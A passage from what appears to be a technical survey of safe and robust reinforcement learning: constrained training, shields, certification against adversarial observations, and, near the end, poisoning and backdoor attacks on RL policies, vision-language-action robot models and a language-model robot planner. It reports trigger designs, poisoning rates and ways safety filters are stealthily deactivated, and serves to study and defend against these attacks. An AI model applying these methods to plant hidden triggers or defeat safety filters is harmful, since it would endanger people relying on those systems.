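If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a policy with a cost of 25 per episode is unsafe 25 times per episode. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) point out in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average. A state-wise constraint handles such cases by applying to every step.

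Checking each state separately is not enough to enforce a safety constraint, because a state can be safe now but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall even if it starts braking immediately.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) trains a network to recognise states from which the policy is likely to violate a safety limit soon. In the simplest version of its measure, the risk of a state is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 50 steps away gives a risk of 0.61, and one 200 steps away gives 0.13. The risk is zero only if the policy never causes a violation from that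 state. When the change that would raise the return conflicts with the change that would lower the risk, the method removes the conflicting part of each before updating the policy.

In an emergency-braking task, the resulting policy stayed safe from every starting state tested and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average. The proof that an update improves both return and risk assumes exact gradients and a small enough step, but neural network training uses estimated gradients.

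Sometimes no policy can guarantee safety forever. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar therefore add an emergency controller that makes the chance of remaining safe fall as slowly as possible over time. For example, cutting the probability of leaving the safe states from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the chance of staying safe for 100 steps from 37% to 90%. A second controller optimises performance, and the emergency controller is designed for the worst action that this second controller could take.

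### Keeping within the limit while learning

A robot arm that learns in a factory could injure someone on its first day, so it must respect safety limits during training as well as afterwards. This is called safe exploration. It requires some prior knowledge of the system, because nobody can guarantee that an action is safe in a completely unknown one.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a rough model of how the system behaves and a known bound on the model's error. Their method works as follows:

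1. Draw many possible versions of the system that are consistent with this starting knowledge.
2. Find the policy with the highest predicted return among those that keep the expected cost below a slightly stricter limit in every version.
3. Require the policy to visit enough uncertain situations to be informative. If the highest-return policy already does this, the requirement changes nothing.
4. Run the policy for one episode, then use the data to improve the model and adjust the versions that no longer fit.
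5. Stop when no safe policy would be informative enough.

A policy that is safe in all the versions is safe in reality if at least one version is close enough to the real system. If each version has a 1% chance of being close enough, about 300 versions give a 95% chance that at least one is. The number required grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If the chance is 1% for one quantity, it is 0.01% for two, and the method needs about 30,000 versions. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

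With high probability, the expected cost provably stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that the random noise is normally distributed and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, in every system consistent with the initial knowledge. Because the guarantee covers only expected cost, the actual cost of an unlucky episode can still exceed the limit.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the method stayed within the limit throughout training and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also tested a neural network version, which the proof doesn't cover, on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a stack of tyres. The car first learned from recordings of real runs, then improved on its starting policy without breaking the limit in any of the three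 training runs.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, aim to avoid unsafe states altogether during training. They assume that the designer already has a policy that stays in safe states, even if it performs poorly, and they collect all training data with it or from safe recordings. The danger is that the agent never sees what unsafe actions lead to, so it may overestimate their value. The method therefore keeps the value estimates and the new policy close to the safe policy $\pi_b$. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimated value in the next state, whereas this method uses

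$$\beta \ln \sum_a \pi_b(a \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the agent closer to the safe policy.

Suppose the safe policy goes left 99% of the time. Left is worth 1 point, but the agent wrongly estimates that right is worth 5. Ordinary Q-learning would value the state at 5, while the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 1.4, but the new policy would still go right 36% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 5 reduces this to about 2%, so $\beta$ has to be large enough to offset errors in the estimates.

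On a small frozen-lake grid, the method learned to do better than the safe policy it started from. In a pole-balancing task with two actions, it consistently reached the best possible score, while most other methods failed or were unstable. It did worse when it had continuous actions and had to learn the safe policy from recordings. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned copy of that policy.

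*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that adapt to a new task by using a record of earlier episodes, without changing their weights. Its method, A-Lag, makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, using a multiplier that is updated after each episode. A-Lag had a lower average cost than an earlier method in all five test environments, but also a lower final return in four. It cannot guarantee that the policy stays within its cost budget. The multiplier starts at zero, so it can't prevent the policy from exceeding the budget in the first episode, and the method predicts only the cost of the next step.

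### Which methods meet the limit?

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. Robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and entering a hazardous area or hitting an object counts as a safety violation. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes it as one of the most popular benchmarks in the field.

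*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated and extended Safety Gym. Its 20 navigation tasks resemble the original ones, and its six velocity tasks require robots to run without going too fast. The paper compared eight constrained methods with ordinary PPO, using a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table gives results for six of the methods, with rewards as a percentage of PPO's. PCPO and CUP take a step towards higher reward and then move the policy back towards the limit.

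| Method | Navigation tasks within limit | Median reward | Velocity tasks within limit | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 0 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 6 | 100% |
| PPO, multiplier | 14 of 20 | 26% | 5 of 6 | 56% |
| PPO, PID multiplier | 9 of 20 | 12% | 6 of 6 | 62% |
| TRPO, multiplier | 8 of 20 | 66% | 4 of 6 | 56% |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 57% | 6 of 6 | 52% |
| PCPO | 9 of 20 | 25% | 6 of 6 | 44% |
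| CUP | 11 of 20 | 25% | 6 of 6 | 57% |

The methods usually met the limit on the velocity tasks but lost roughly half the reward. Navigation was much harder, partly because the layouts are random. PPO with a multiplier met the limit most often, but some of its policies did so by barely attempting the task. In one button-pressing task, for example, it stayed at about half the limit and earned 1% of plain PPO's reward. When the robot was a racing car, all eight methods broke the limit on the button task and earned almost no reward. Some of the failures in the table were narrow and could be due to chance.

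During training, the cost swung further above and below the limit for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier than for CPO. The cost spent less time far above the limit with the PID version of the multiplier than with the ordinary one.

The ranking also depends on the implementation. On four navigation tasks, OpenAI's original version of CPO had costs of 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit, while Ji and colleagues' version had costs of 1.1 to 1.8 times the limit. For PPO with a multiplier, OpenAI's version met the limit on all four tasks, while Ji and colleagues' version met it on only two.

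### Is a safe policy robust?

A policy that meets its limit in ordinary use may break it when an attacker alters its observations. The can-collecting robot with an allowance of 20 strandings is an easy target because it already uses the whole allowance. If an attacker makes a low battery look full, the robot always searches and strands itself 83 times per 1,000 steps instead of 20. Its reward also rises from 1.39 to 1.58 points per step, so an operator who monitors only the reward would see an improvement.

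Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that if an attack on observations raises the return of an optimal constrained policy, it also pushes the policy over the safety limit. Such a policy has the highest return of any policy within the limit. The attack in effect replaces it with another policy, so if that policy has a higher return, it must be over the limit.

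One attack raises the policy's expected reward, and another raises its expected cost. Both use gradients to find the false observation that triggers the most rewarding or most costly action in the true state. The attacks were tested on simulated cars, drones and ants trained by PPO with a PID multiplier. In the "run" tasks, the agents had to run fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In the "circle" tasks, they earned reward for circling but had to stay inside a smaller safe region.

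Liu and colleagues then trained new policies under the reward-raising attack, gradually increasing its strength. The table gives each policy's reward without an attack, followed by its average cost under whichever of the two attacks did more damage.

| Task | Ordinary constrained training | Training under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561, cost 184 | 498, cost 0.04 |
| Drone, run | 346, cost 79 | 226, cost 6.6 |
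| Ant, run | 703, cost 121 | 596, cost 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447, cost 89 | 275, cost 2.2 |
| Drone, circle | 707, cost 24 | 358, cost 6.8 |
| Ant, circle | 187, cost 81 | 123, cost 5.7 |

Without an attack, the ordinary policies' average costs ranged from 0 to 4.6. The reward-raising attack did about as much damage as the cost-raising one, or more, on every task except the drone's circle task. It raised the reward on four tasks but lowered it on the car's and drone's circle tasks, where an operator could have noticed the attack.

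Attacks designed to reduce reward can be poor tests of safety. The maximal action difference attack, which picks the observation that changes the policy's actions most, often failed to raise the cost, possibly because it kept the robots away from dangerous areas. Defences designed to protect reward can also fail to keep the cost low. A version of SA-Reg, the smoothness penalty, cut the car's highest cost in the run task from 184 to 14, but left the ant's at 123.

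Training under attack reduced the cost much more reliably but didn't eliminate it, and it lowered the normal reward by 11% to 49%. Liu and colleagues tested the policies with the same kinds of attack, at the same strength, as they used in training. Like Robust Sarsa, these attacks don't plan a series of deceptions, so an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against the finished policy might find failures that the tests missed.

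## Safety filters and proofs of worst-case behaviour

Constrained training reduces the harm a policy causes on average, but it doesn't block the dangerous actions the policy still picks. A safety filter, or shield, checks each proposed action while the policy runs and replaces any that could lead to harm, which can make an unsafe policy safe. A certificate leaves the policy unchanged. It is a proof, completed before the policy runs, that the policy's action or return stays within stated bounds for every permitted false observation.

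### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game. The system picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome that a model of the task allows. Before training, a program looks for the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid harm forever, whatever the environment does.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of six cells. Cell 6 is a hole, and cells 4 and 5 are icy. The robot can go left, go right or stay, but on ice it may slide one cell to the right whatever it does. The program works backwards from the hole:

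1. It removes cell 6, which is unsafe.
2. It removes cell 5, because a robot there may slide into the hole.
3. It removes cell 4, because a robot there may slide to cell 5.
4. It keeps cells 1 to 3, because a robot there can always stay or go left.

The shield then has to block only one action, going right from cell 3. A robot in cell 4 is still unharmed, but no action is guaranteed to keep it safe.

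The model can be rough as long as it includes everything that could happen. In one example, Alshiekh and colleagues control the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The model specifies only that 1 to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and that 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by up to 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4. The learner can then learn to save energy within these limits.

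A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe actions after the policy has chosen. Replacement also works with an already trained policy. But if the shield replaces actions during training, the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay in place afterwards.

Computing each shield in these experiments took at most two seconds. In one task, a robot on a 9-by-9 grid must not hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a simple driving task, an ordinary DQN policy was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield that made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out did not change the score.

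Strict shields can be too cautious when accidents are unlikely. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of sliding at each step on ice and otherwise moves as intended. If it steps onto cell 4 and heads straight back, its chance of ever reaching the hole is 1.1%. From cell 5, the chance is 11%. A shield that accepts a risk of up to 5% per decision would allow a move to cell 4 but not to cell 5. However, the risk adds up over repeated decisions. After 100 such trips to cell 4, the robot has a 67% chance of having fallen in.

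*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes shields with adjustable risk limits. The tool builds the model automatically from the code of small grid worlds, such as one with a slippery path beside lava and one with an opponent that chases the agent.

### Barrier functions and recovery policies

A table of safe states is impractical for a car, whose position and speed vary continuously. A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. An action $u$ is acceptable if

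$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, $h$ shrinks no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$ and never becomes negative. The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition:

$$\min_u \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

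Take the earlier example of a car that travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. At distance $d$ and speed $v$, it can still stop in time if $h = d - v^2/16$ is not negative. The condition then limits the acceleration $a$ to

$$a \le 8\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table shows what happens with $\alpha = 0.5$ if the policy asks to speed up at 1 metre per second squared.

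| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 75 | +7 | +1 |
| 50 m | 25 | −3 | −3 |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 | −8 |

Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. The distance $d$ alone would not work because its rate of change depends on the car's current speed, not its acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to correct until it was too late.

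Another option is to learn the filter. Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains one network to estimate the risk of a future violation and a separate recovery policy to reduce that risk. The recovery policy takes over when the proposed action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold. This method doesn't need a formula or an explicit model, but it doesn't prove that the policy is safe, because the risk estimates may be wrong in states that training rarely visited.

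The discount factor and threshold also determine how early the recovery policy takes over. The risk estimate discounts later violations in the same way as Hao and colleagues' measure, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over only when the violation is at most 11 steps away. That is too late for a robot that needs 15 steps to stop.

### How filters fail

A shield or barrier function guarantees safety only if its model and its estimate of the current state are correct, and its definition of what is unsafe is complete. For example, the guarantee may not hold for a robot on ice if the model assumes a surface with more grip.

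If the ice starts at cell 3, the model is wrong. The shield lets the robot stand on that cell, and the robot may slide into the hole. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that behave as the model allows.

If an attacker shifts the robot's observed position one cell to the left, a robot in cell 3 appears to be in cell 2, and the shield lets it go right, onto the ice. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) shows that false sensor data can make a simulated pendulum leave its safe set despite a running safety filter. If the designer knows that the error is never more than one cell, the shield can also block going right whenever the robot appears to be in cell 2. This keeps the robot safe but leaves it fewer allowed moves. In the *Seaquest* experiment, the shield took the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator,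 while the policy saw only the screen. A shield for a real robot would usually have to rely on sensors that an attacker might also tamper with.

If the designer listed only the hole as unsafe and someone leaves a cable in cell 2, the shield lets the robot drive over the cable. In other tasks, the harm is easy to define, but the states from which it can be avoided are too hard to compute. A shield that stops a Go program from losing would need the set of positions from which the program can always win, which amounts to solving Go.

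### Safe sets learned from data

When nobody has a model, a program can try to learn the safe set from recorded transitions. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, look for a set with the following property: from every state in it, some policy keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a risk and not a perturbation budget.) Their method works as follows:

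1. Start with every state that satisfies the safety rule.
2. Estimate from the data the best chance of staying in the set for $N$ steps from each state, and subtract a margin for uncertainty.
3. Drop the states where the result is below $1-\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat with the smaller set until no more states drop out.
5. Check the final set on fresh data that played no part in choosing it.

The last step matters because a set can look safe by luck in the data that produced it. The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a set meets the standard if at most 5% of $N$-step runs leave it. With a confidence level of 99%, there is at most a 1% chance of drawing data on which a set that fails this standard passes the check.

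The proof assumes that transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. During learning, the method also needs a small safe set to start from. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that recovery methods instead need a fallback controller, which many physical systems don't have.

They tested the method on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The state has two variables, position and speed, and the program divided them into a grid of 6,000 points. The table shows results over 30 training runs for DQN and for Sarsa.

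| Learner | Runs with no violation, without and with shield | Runs that reached the goal, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9, 30 | 23, 28 |
| Sarsa | 9, 30 | 23, 20 |

Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in ten. The proof also doesn't cover the experiment, because the car's motion has no randomness. Its chance of landing in a given region therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as its starting position changes, and a weighted sum of smooth features can't reproduce such a jump exactly. The researchers also tuned the uncertainty margin by hand. The result is good evidence that the shield helps in practice, but it doesn't demonstrate a certified level of safety.

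### Certifying a single action

The simplest certificate for a policy covers one decision. For a DQN policy, interval bounds can show that the chosen action's lowest possible value across all permitted observations is higher than the highest possible value of any other action, so no permitted attack can change the action.

Interval bounds become loose in large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and adding random noise to its input. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, an attack much smaller than $\sigma$ shifts the curve only slightly. The network then receives almost the same mixture of inputs as it would without the attack, so its average output can't change much.

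Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation and pick the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action provably stays the same under any attack of size up to

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs.

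With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.042. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the averages stayed the same, but it also brings them closer together. If they move to 0.7 and 0.6, the radius falls to 0.027. Because the averages come from a finite sample, the program uses a conservative estimate of each, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

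A certified action is stable but not necessarily good. For example, a policy that always brakes has a perfect certificate at every step, including steps where braking is the wrong action.

### Why the return is harder to certify

If certificates cover every action in an episode, an attack within the limit cannot change any of them, so the return stays the same. But if they cover only 495 of 500 steps, an attacker may be able to choose between two actions at each of the other five, which allows up to 32 different trajectories. Each changed action also leads to states that the original episode never visited, where more actions may be open to attack. With 20 such choices, the number of possible trajectories exceeds a million.

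One method in *CROP* searches these branches, certifying actions where it can and following every action that an attacker might be able to cause. It then reports the lowest return it finds. *CROP* tests its certificates on nine training methods in two Atari games, a highway driving task and CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart. The paper reports that its lower bounds were often close to the returns measured under actual attacks. In *Pong*, states with stable actions appeared in a regular cycle.

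In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) argue that protecting every action is unnecessary because some actions hardly matter. They therefore certify the total return directly and let individual actions change.

### Smoothing a whole episode

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds fresh noise to every observation. The attacker has a budget $B$ for the whole episode, with

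$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2 + \|\delta_2\|^2 + \dots} \le B,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$. The attacker can save this budget for important moments. If the noisy policy reaches some target return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it still reaches the target with probability at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\Big).$$

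| $B/\sigma$ | Guaranteed chance if $p$ = 90% | Guaranteed chance if $p$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 97% |
| 1 | 61% | 91% |
| 2 | 24% | 63% |

Repeating the calculation for many targets gives a lower bound on the average return.

The proof is harder than for image classifiers because the attacker can watch how the noise affects early actions and adapt its later changes, so the attacked observations no longer follow a simple shifted bell curve. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting doesn't help in the worst case. Over all possible games and policies, no attacker does more damage than one that uses its whole budget on a single number in the first observation. They also construct a game where an attacker does exactly that much damage, so a better bound would have to use knowledge of the particular game.

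The guarantee is a probability over the noise and the game's own randomness, so any single episode may still go badly. The value of $p$ is also uncertain, because it has to be estimated from test episodes. If 9,000 of 10,000 test episodes reach the target, a standard calculation gives 99% confidence that $p$ is at least 88.5%. With $B/\sigma = 1$, using this lower bound instead of the observed 90% reduces the guaranteed chance of reaching the target under attack from 61% to 58%. There is up to a 1% chance that the test episodes were unusually lucky and even 58% is too high.

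Kumar and colleagues tested the method on *Pong*, *Freeway*, CartPole and Mountain Car. On *Pong* and CartPole, the smoothed policy's proven lower bound was higher than the measured average return of an undefended policy under attack. This is a strong result for image inputs, but the attack budget is small compared with those in other experiments. In Sun and colleagues' *Pong* experiment, the attacker could change each of 28,224 inputs by 0.0002, which uses a total budget of about 1.1 over 1,000 steps. Against that budget, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, even a policy that normally succeeds 99% of the time would be guaranteed only about a 0.1% chance of success. More noise would improve the guarantee but make the game harder to see.

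### Certificates for risk-averse goals

A guaranteed average can still hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $G$ is the return. Suppose a policy earns 10 points in 90% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its average is 9, but this measure gives 8.4 with $\beta = -0.1$ and 4.5 with $\beta = -0.5$. A policy that always earns 8 points scores 8 whatever the value of $\beta$.

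The method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the average return by optimisation. It considers every probability distribution over episodes that is close enough to the one without an attack, instead of searching over attacks. These include every distribution the attacker can cause and some it can't, so the bound holds but may be lower than necessary. The optimisation problem then has only two unknowns.

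For attacks limited by the sum of the absolute changes, Li and colleagues measure closeness by total variation distance and prove that this distance is at most $2\Phi(B/2\sigma) - 1$. When $B/\sigma = 1$, the bound is 0.38, so an attack could lower a 90% chance of success by at most 38 percentage points, to 52%. The formula of Kumar and colleagues gives 61% at the same ratio.

The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. This may not be very restrictive, because Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attack is the worst case for reaching a target return. But Li and colleagues adopt the assumption without proving it for their own measure.

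They computed bounds at 99% confidence for CartPole, a simulated lunar lander and a machine that wears out, all small tasks with between one and eight state variables. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary ones, especially against attackers with large budgets, even when the certified quantity was the plain average. Too much caution lowered the bound, however. For the lunar lander, it rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

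The worn machine example suggests why risk aversion can help against false readings. A repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5, so the best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes some threshold. A risk-averse policy sets a lower threshold. A badly worn machine's wear is then further above the threshold, so a false reading is less likely to prevent the repair. If the threshold is too low, the policy wastes money on repairs.

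These guarantees again weaken as the budget grows. The lunar lander experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a budget of 0.2, the limit on total variation distance is already 0.95, so the certified average must be close to the worst return the noisy policy can produce. This may also be why training against bad outcomes helped most at large budgets.

### Following whole sets of observations

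Smoothing needs no model of the environment, but it guarantees only probabilities. With an exact model, reachability analysis can rule out failure in every run the model allows. Starting from a set of possible states, a program calculates a set containing every action the policy might take on any permitted observation, then a set containing every state those actions could lead to, and repeats this until the end of the task. If none of the sets of states includes a collision, no permitted attack can cause one.

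Each set is slightly larger than necessary, and the excess carries over to later steps, so a safe policy can be impossible to verify. If every step made the set an extra 5% wider and nothing shrank it again, after 100 steps it would be about 131 times as wide as necessary.

In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train policies to keep these sets small. They describe each set as a zonotope, which is a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move a limited distance from it. Unlike separate intervals, a zonotope records how quantities vary together, so subtracting a neuron's output from itself gives exactly zero.

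During training, the program passes the whole set of permitted observations through the policy network. It computes the usual learning signal from the centre of the resulting set of actions and penalises the size of that set, which makes the network less sensitive. One version also penalises the spread of the estimated values.

The tests covered a pendulum, a drone moving up and down, a vehicle steering round an obstacle and a drone flying in a vertical plane. These systems have two to six state variables, and each task lasted three to eight simulated seconds. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The program could verify the new policies for perturbations up to nine times as large as it could for policies trained in other ways. Verification was also much faster. The table shows how many seconds four verification programs took on the obstacle task.

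| Program | Ordinary policy | Set-based policy |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | failed | 4 |
| NNV | failed | 1,903 |

Wendl and colleagues certify the return using rewards that fall with distance from the goal, and at every step they calculate the reward at the point in the set farthest from the goal. There may be no single run that is this far from the goal at every step, so the true worst-case return can be higher than the certified one. It lies between the certified return and the lowest return measured under attack.

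In this comparison, policies adversarially trained on gradient attacks did better than ordinary ones under the same kind of attack, but their certified returns were no better. The improvement may have been real and still have left them open to untested attacks.

The version of set-based training that penalises only the spread of actions has the best guarantees against large perturbations, but it can do worse than ordinary training when perturbations are small or absent. For instance, the vertical drone flies more slowly to its target. The guarantee also holds only if the real system behaves like the model, an assumption shields also depend on.

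No verification program can yet compute the sets of reachable states for the one-legged Hopper robot, which the attack experiments treat as a small task. Wendl and colleagues' Hopper policy took nearly eight times as long as usual to train, and they could test it only with random noise and the maximal action difference attack. It held up better than the alternatives, but Robust Sarsa and learned attackers have often done far more damage than either.

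## Poisoned training and hidden triggers

An attacker with access to a policy's training can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. Poisoning means altering the rewards, observations or environment that a policy learns from. Some poisoning makes the policy act as the attacker wants all the time. A backdoor leaves the policy's behaviour normal until a trigger appears, such as a small coloured patch in the camera image. Attacks on a finished policy, such as false observations and adversarial opponents, instead exploit mistakes left by training that nobody tampered with.

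### How false rewards teach a behaviour

A reinforcement learner makes actions more likely when reward follows them, whatever the reason for the reward. The delivery robot's fast route is worth 7 points on average, and its slow route is worth 5. An attacker who wants the robot to go slowly subtracts 3 points after every fast trip, which lowers the fast route's apparent value to 4, and leaves the rewards for slow trips unchanged. The robot learns to take the slow route and then rarely tries the fast one, so the attacker rarely has to alter a reward.

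Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such attacks in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. Their attacker wants the agent to follow a complete target policy, and knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the agent's learning algorithm. The attacker can always make the target policy optimal by altering rewards, though the changes may have to be large. Altering transitions doesn't always work. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, changing where actions lead cannot make one policy better than another.

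In a simulated task with four states, a standard learning algorithm learned the target policy, and the attacker's average effort per step fell towards zero. The proof covers any learner whose total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so a better learning algorithm does not protect against the attack. But few attackers would know a real robot's transition probabilities exactly.

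### Backdoors in reinforcement learning policies

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning policies, using six Atari games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of the screen. They considered two attackers. The stronger one runs the training as a hired service and can change observations, actions and rewards. The weaker one supplies a tampered environment, so it can change only observations and rewards.

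Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to teach policies a chosen action. With the patch on screen, the policies took that action 99% to 100% of the time. In *Breakout*, they lost a life after an average of about 25 states with the patch, compared with 723 for an ordinary policy shown the same patch. Without the patch, they lasted about as long as the ordinary policy.

That attack gave a fixed reward for the attacker's chosen action and a fixed penalty for any other. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that fixed amounts can fail in two ways. If another action leads to enough reward later, the fixed reward doesn't outweigh it. The policy may also learn to take a longer route to collect the fixed reward more often, which lowers its normal return and could expose the attack.

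SleeperNets instead adapts the false rewards to each completed episode. The attacker, who has broken into the training computer, changes observations and rewards but not actions. Under idealised conditions, the best policy in the poisoned task is provably also the best in the original task, except that it takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. A better learning algorithm would therefore only learn the backdoor more reliably.

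The table compares SleeperNets with two earlier attacks. Each entry gives the attack's success rate, then the poisoned policy's return without the trigger as a percentage of an unpoisoned policy's return, capped at 100%.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | 100%, 99% | 57%, 91% | 0.2%, 100% |
| Robot car avoiding hazards | 100%, 97% | 87%, 81% | 71%, 84% |
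| Bitcoin trading | 100%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 39%, 100% |
| Car racing | 100%, 97% | 73%, 27% | 44%, 98% |
| *Breakout* | 100%, 100% | 100%, 98% | 99%, 84% |
| *Q\*bert* | 100%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 47%, 100% |

Rathbun and colleagues report altering less than 0.05% of the training observations, and 0.0006% in the trading task. The versions of earlier attacks they tested couldn't change the agent's actions during training, so the originals might have done better.

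### Robot policies that learn from demonstrations

Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The models attacked in this work learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) altered some of the 432 recordings used to adapt one such model, OpenVLA-7B. They wanted a simulated robot arm to open its gripper, dropping whatever it held, when a red circle appeared in the corner of the image or a certain word appeared in the instruction. The attacker had no access to the model or the training code.

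| Recordings altered | Success with visual trigger | Success with text trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.31% | 98.7% | 31.2% |

The smallest share amounts to only one or two recordings. The policies with a visual trigger kept at least 98.5% of their normal success rate. Text triggers were unreliable when few recordings were altered, and their results varied widely between the three training runs. These results show that a visual trigger alone is enough, although a survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), describes DropVLA as needing a visual and a text trigger together.

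The circle's shape, size and transparency made no difference, but its position did. With the circle in the middle of the image, the visual attack succeeded only 0.5% of the time. This sensitivity to position may explain why the attack worked in only 20% of 200 trials on a real robot arm, with 4% of the recordings altered. The trigger in those trials was a blue cube that shifted within the image as the arm and camera moved.

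Later attacks have used other triggers and goals. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the robot's own starting state, so there is no odd object to notice. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) aims to take over a robot's whole trajectory after poisoning 1% of the training data.

The poisoning rates in these studies don't carry over to reinforcement learning. An attacker who poisons demonstrations can record the wrong action directly, but one who poisons rewards has to get the policy to discover and prefer that action. Both kinds of training still produce a network that maps observations to actions, and either network can perform normally while containing a backdoor. Defences that examine the trained network or its actions can therefore apply to both.

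### A trigger word for a robot planner

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on language models that write step-by-step plans for household robots. These planners learned from example plans, without reinforcement learning. The attacker tampered only with a small set of extra parameters that adapts a shared language model to a particular robot.

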